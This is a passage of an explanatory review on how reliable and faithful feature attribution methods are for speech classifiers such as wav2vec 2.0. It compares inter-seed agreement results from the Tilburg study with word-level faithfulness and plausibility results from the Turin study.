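The visual pathway also gave extra weight to words at the start of a caption. Captions tend to begin with the main object, as in "two zebras are grazing in tall grass on a savannah", so the extra weight helps to predict the photograph.

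Kádár and colleagues found a similar contrast between the pathways using a method that removes nothing from the input and does not share the weaknesses of word omission. They measured how closely each unit's activation was associated with particular sequences of words or of grammatical labels. The text pathway had stronger associations than the visual pathway mainly for the grammatical labels.

### Applying attribution methods to speech

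When the input is a recording instead of a written caption, the researcher has to decide how long a piece to remove and what to replace it with. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested how much such choices affect the results.

They borrow two terms from psychometrics. A method is reliable if repeating the measurement under similar conditions gives the same answer. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which for feature attribution means finding the parts of the input that determine the output. They study reliability, which they consider a precondition for testing validity.

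The researchers fine-tuned the base version of wav2vec 2.0 to identify a speaker's gender, identify the speaker, and classify spoken commands. The first two tasks used 12,040 Common Voice recordings, 301 from each of 40 speakers. The commands came from Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of requests to a home voice assistant. For each command, the model had to identify an action, an object and a location.

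They trained nine versions of the model for each task, which differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices during training. The convolutional layers stayed fixed, so all nine versions passed identical vectors to the transformer. The table gives their average accuracy and their agreement on the recordings that at least one version got wrong. An agreement of 0 is chance level, and 1 is complete agreement.

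| Task | Accuracy | Agreement on difficult recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.9% | 0.36 |
| Speaker | 99.0% | 0.68 |
| Action | 99.7% | 0.52 |
| Object | 99.9% | 0.60 |
| Location | 99.9% | 0.59 |

They then applied four standard attribution methods:

- Saliency calculates how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up such responses while the input changes gradually from silence to the actual recording.
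- Feature Ablation replaces one piece of the input at a time with silence and measures the change in the output, much like the omission score.
- LIME silences many random combinations of pieces and fits a simple model that estimates the effect of each piece.

The researchers applied each method to three forms of the input: the waveform, a spectrogram and the output of the convolutional layers. Since wav2vec 2.0 can't take a spectrogram as input, they added a step that converts the spectrogram back into a waveform before it reaches the model.

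They also varied how much audio each score covered. At the finest level, the two gradient methods scored every input value, of which a waveform has 16,000 per second. Silencing single values would have taken too much computation, so for Feature Ablation and LIME they silenced 10 milliseconds of the waveform at a time. They then added up the scores over 20-millisecond frames or averaged them over whole words, which they located by forced alignment. With Feature Ablation and LIME, they also tried silencing whole words.

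### Agreement between training runs

To measure reliability, Shen and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 20% of the input in two versions of the model:

ISA = (1/N) Σₙ |top(Aᵢ)ₙ ∩ top(Aⱼ)ₙ| / |top(Aᵢ)ₙ|

ISA stands for inter-seed agreement. N is the number of recordings, and top(Aᵢ)ₙ is the set of highest-scoring pieces of recording n in version i. A three-second recording has about 150 frames, so each version has about 30 frames in its top 20%. If two versions share 12 of these, their agreement is 0.4. With random scores, they would share about 6, for an agreement of 0.2. Nine versions make 36 pairs for each condition.

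Without averaging, agreement was mostly below 0.6. Integrated Gradients generally did best but stayed below 0.5 for most tasks. Its best result was a median of about 0.7 for gender, when the input was the output of the convolutional layers, though agreement varied widely between pairs. LIME was often barely better than random scores. The choice of method affected agreement more than the form of the input did.

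Averaging the scores over frames or words did not raise agreement much, which surprised Shen and colleagues because averaging normally smooths out small variations. Even for commands, where a few words should determine the answer, agreement never exceeded 0.6.

Silencing whole words gave much higher agreement on the command tasks, for every form of input. Agreement was lower for location than for action and object, perhaps because several words in a command can indicate the location, or because some commands do not mention a room and so no single word determines the answer. For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

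Agreement is in one respect easier to reach at the word level. The top 20% of a five-word command is a single word, so two versions agree completely if they have the same highest-scoring word. But this was also true when the researchers averaged fine-grained scores over words, and agreement was much lower with that method. The improvement must therefore come mainly from removing the whole word at once.

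### Why a few milliseconds are not a small word

The average word in Mohebbi and colleagues' French recordings can be divided into about 37 pieces of 10 milliseconds. If *heat* is that long, silencing one piece leaves more than 97% of the word, so the model can still recognise it and its output hardly changes. The scores then consist largely of small random differences, and two versions of the model will rank the pieces differently. Shen and colleagues likewise suggest that the effects are small and noisy because neighbouring pieces of speech contain much the same information.

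This also explains why averaging afterwards fails. Suppose silencing any one piece of *heat* lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.001, while silencing the entire word lowers it by 0.6. The 37 small effects add up to only 0.037, so neither their sum nor their average shows the joint effect of 0.6. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale with *laptop computer* in the caption, where either word could make up for the loss of the other.

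Plosives such as /p/ include a brief silence, so a short gap in the middle of a vowel may also suggest a consonant that the speaker never said. *Listening with Attention* (2026), a study of explanations for speech recognition, similarly warns that simple masking can break the continuity of speech.

Gender and speaker identity raise another difficulty. A person's voice is audible throughout the recording, so silencing one word leaves plenty of evidence of both, and a method that removes one piece at a time will show little effect.

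The redundancy also weakens Shen and colleagues' central assumption that versions of a model that start from the same pretrained weights and reach similar accuracy use similar parts of the input. If any of several cues is enough to identify a speaker, one version might use pitch in the vowels and another the sound of /s/. A perfectly accurate attribution method would then give different answers for the two versions. Low agreement may therefore reflect real differences between the models as well as faults in the method.

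The two explanations are hard to separate with this design. A better test would be to train all the versions on recordings with one planted cue, such as a tone at a known moment, and check whether the methods find it. Repeating the analysis on the same model would not help much, because Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Feature Ablation should give the same scores every time.

Still, the low agreement is a practical problem whatever its cause, because an Integrated Gradients explanation of one model's decision may not apply to an equally accurate model from another training run.

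### Word-level explanations from Turin

The condition that worked for commands closely follows an earlier study at the Politecnico di Torino and Bocconi University in Milan. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, used forced alignment to locate each word and silenced words either one at a time or in random combinations, as in LIME. The score for silencing a single word is

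r(xᵢ) = f(k | x) − f(k | x∖xᵢ)

where f(k | x) is the probability of class k for recording x, and x∖xᵢ is the recording with word i silenced. The table gives their word scores for the command "Turn up the bedroom heat".

| Prediction | *Turn* | *up* | *the* | *bedroom* | *heat* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
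| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Most of these scores are what a person would expect, but *the* counts for slightly more than *turn* in the prediction of "increase". If the aligner placed the boundary between *up* and *the* a little early, silencing *the* would also have cut off the end of *up*. The score could then measure the model's behaviour correctly but be misleading about the importance of *the*.

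Pastor and colleagues evaluated their explanations for faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

Pastor and colleagues used two measures of faithfulness from text research. For comprehensiveness, they silenced the highest-scoring words step by step and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class, where a large fall means those words mattered. For sufficiency, they kept only the highest-scoring words and measured the fall again. If it was small, those words were nearly enough on their own. The table compares their LIME version with random scores.

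| Prediction | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random | Sufficiency: LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (English) | 0.638 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.483 |
| Object (English) | 0.663 | 0.251 | 0.077 | 0.447 |
| Location (English) | 0.481 | 0.192 | 0.054 | 0.338 |
| Command type (Italian) | 0.723 | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.558 |
| Emotion (English) | 0.484 | 0.274 | 0.264 | 0.454 |

The explanations clearly beat random scores on every task. The results show that the method's scores predict what happens when several words are silenced together. However, the method finds important words by silencing them, and the measures check those words the same way, so the results can't reveal a problem with silence itself. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge the connection between the method and the measures and plan to look for other measures.

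Thirty-five people with some knowledge of machine learning judged the plausibility of explanations of English and Italian commands. All of them preferred the real explanations to random ones, and they rated the real ones 3.13 out of 4 for English and 3.37 for Italian. These ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, since people would probably expect *heat* to decide the object whether or not the model worked that way. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating plausibility and faithfulness as one property, because a convincing but wrong explanation may be worse than an obviously poor one when legal decisions depend on it.

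### Whether the two studies conflict

The Turin and Tilburg studies both got good results when they silenced whole words in Fluent Speech Commands to explain a base wav2vec 2.0 model. The Turin researchers also expected word-level explanations to be less useful for identifying speakers, and the Tilburg study later found low agreement on that task. Their overall conclusions differ mainly because Shen and colleagues also tested finer time spans and tasks that do not depend on particular words.

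The studies also measured different properties. The Tilburg group measures reliability by comparing several models. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency concern one model at a time, and plausibility concerns the people who read the explanation. A method that always highlighted the first word of a command would be perfectly reliable but almost useless. Explanations of two models could also differ even if each was faithful to its own model.

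The Turin results are therefore not evidence of reliability across training runs, and the Tilburg results are not evidence that word-level explanations are faithful. The dissertation *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem even for text models, because researchers can assess it only indirectly and different measures may lead to different conclusions.

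Both studies also leave out the parts of a recording between words. Pastor and colleagues assume that pauses do not affect the classification because pauses have no meaning. That seems reasonable for commands but is false for some other tasks. In *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), classifiers for clinical speech reached an F1 score of 0.92 on silent segments alone, even after loudness was equalised. The classifiers apparently picked up differences between recording conditions. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a study of fake speech, stretches without speech were also among the most informative parts. A word-level explanation of such a classifier would divide the credit among the words and omit the background noise.

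Background noise also complicates the use of silence. A real pause contains the sound of the room and the microphone, but setting the waveform to zero removes that sound along with the word. If a model recognises speakers partly by their microphones, silencing a word will lower the model's confidence for a reason unrelated to the word.

### Choosing what to explain

Pastor and colleagues also changed the pitch or speed of whole recordings, or added noise or echo, which suits properties that aren't tied to a particular moment. On average, adding noise lowered the probability of the predicted object by 0.43, while raising the pitch lowered it by only 0.04. The noise result shows that the model is fragile, but not that it uses background noise as evidence, since noise also makes the words harder to recognise. The researchers tested only the word scores for faithfulness and plausibility, not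 the results of these changes.

Researchers in Trento raise a more basic objection to word-level explanations. In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation can only be as informative as the features it uses. A waveform shows when something happened but reveals little about frequency, which people need to tell one speech sound from another. MFCCs include frequency, but in a form that is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore favour spectrograms, where a trained reader can recognise vowels and consonants.

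Fucci and colleagues also object to dividing the recording into words before the analysis. Speech models process small frames, and it is unclear whether they rely on stretches shorter or longer than a word. If the analyst removes only whole words, the explanation will consist of words even if the model relies on something else. Fucci and colleagues recommend scoring the smallest units first and then combining the scores by phoneme or word.

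This procedure gave low agreement at Tilburg a year later. The Tilburg results show that the recommended order has a serious practical problem, at least with the four standard methods, because small pieces have small effects and combining those effects does not give the effect of the whole. The results do not refute the argument, because Fucci and colleagues are concerned with accuracy, and word-level scores could be consistent while hiding what happens inside a word.

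Another option is to remove larger pieces of the audio that are not words. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) uses SPES, a method that groups the points of a spectrogram by energy and alters a whole group at a time. A group may contain, for example, the harmonics of a vowel or the noise of a fricative. This retains information about frequency and removes enough sound to affect the output, without assuming that the model processes speech in units of words. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) applies a related method to speech translation to find out why a model chooses the masculine or feminine form of a word. It scores each region of the spectrogram by how much altering it makes one form more likely relative to the other, so sounds that affect both forms equally do not count. The Tilburg agreement measure could show whether these spectrogram maps are more consistent between training runs than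 scores for single frames.

Studies from 2026 still disagree about what makes an attribution method reliable. *Explainability by Design* (2026), which traces fake speech to the system that produced it, compares the importance scores built into its classifier with those from SHAP, a widely used attribution method. The two rankings correlated at 0.72, which the study presents as a sign that the built-in scores are reliable. Shen and colleagues had deliberately avoided comparing methods because they wanted to know whether a single method gives consistent results. Two methods may also agree because they share a weakness, such as replacing speech with silence. *Listening with Attention* concludes that speech recognition still has no widely adopted method that both links each word of a transcript to the right moment in the audio and remains faithful to the model's computation.
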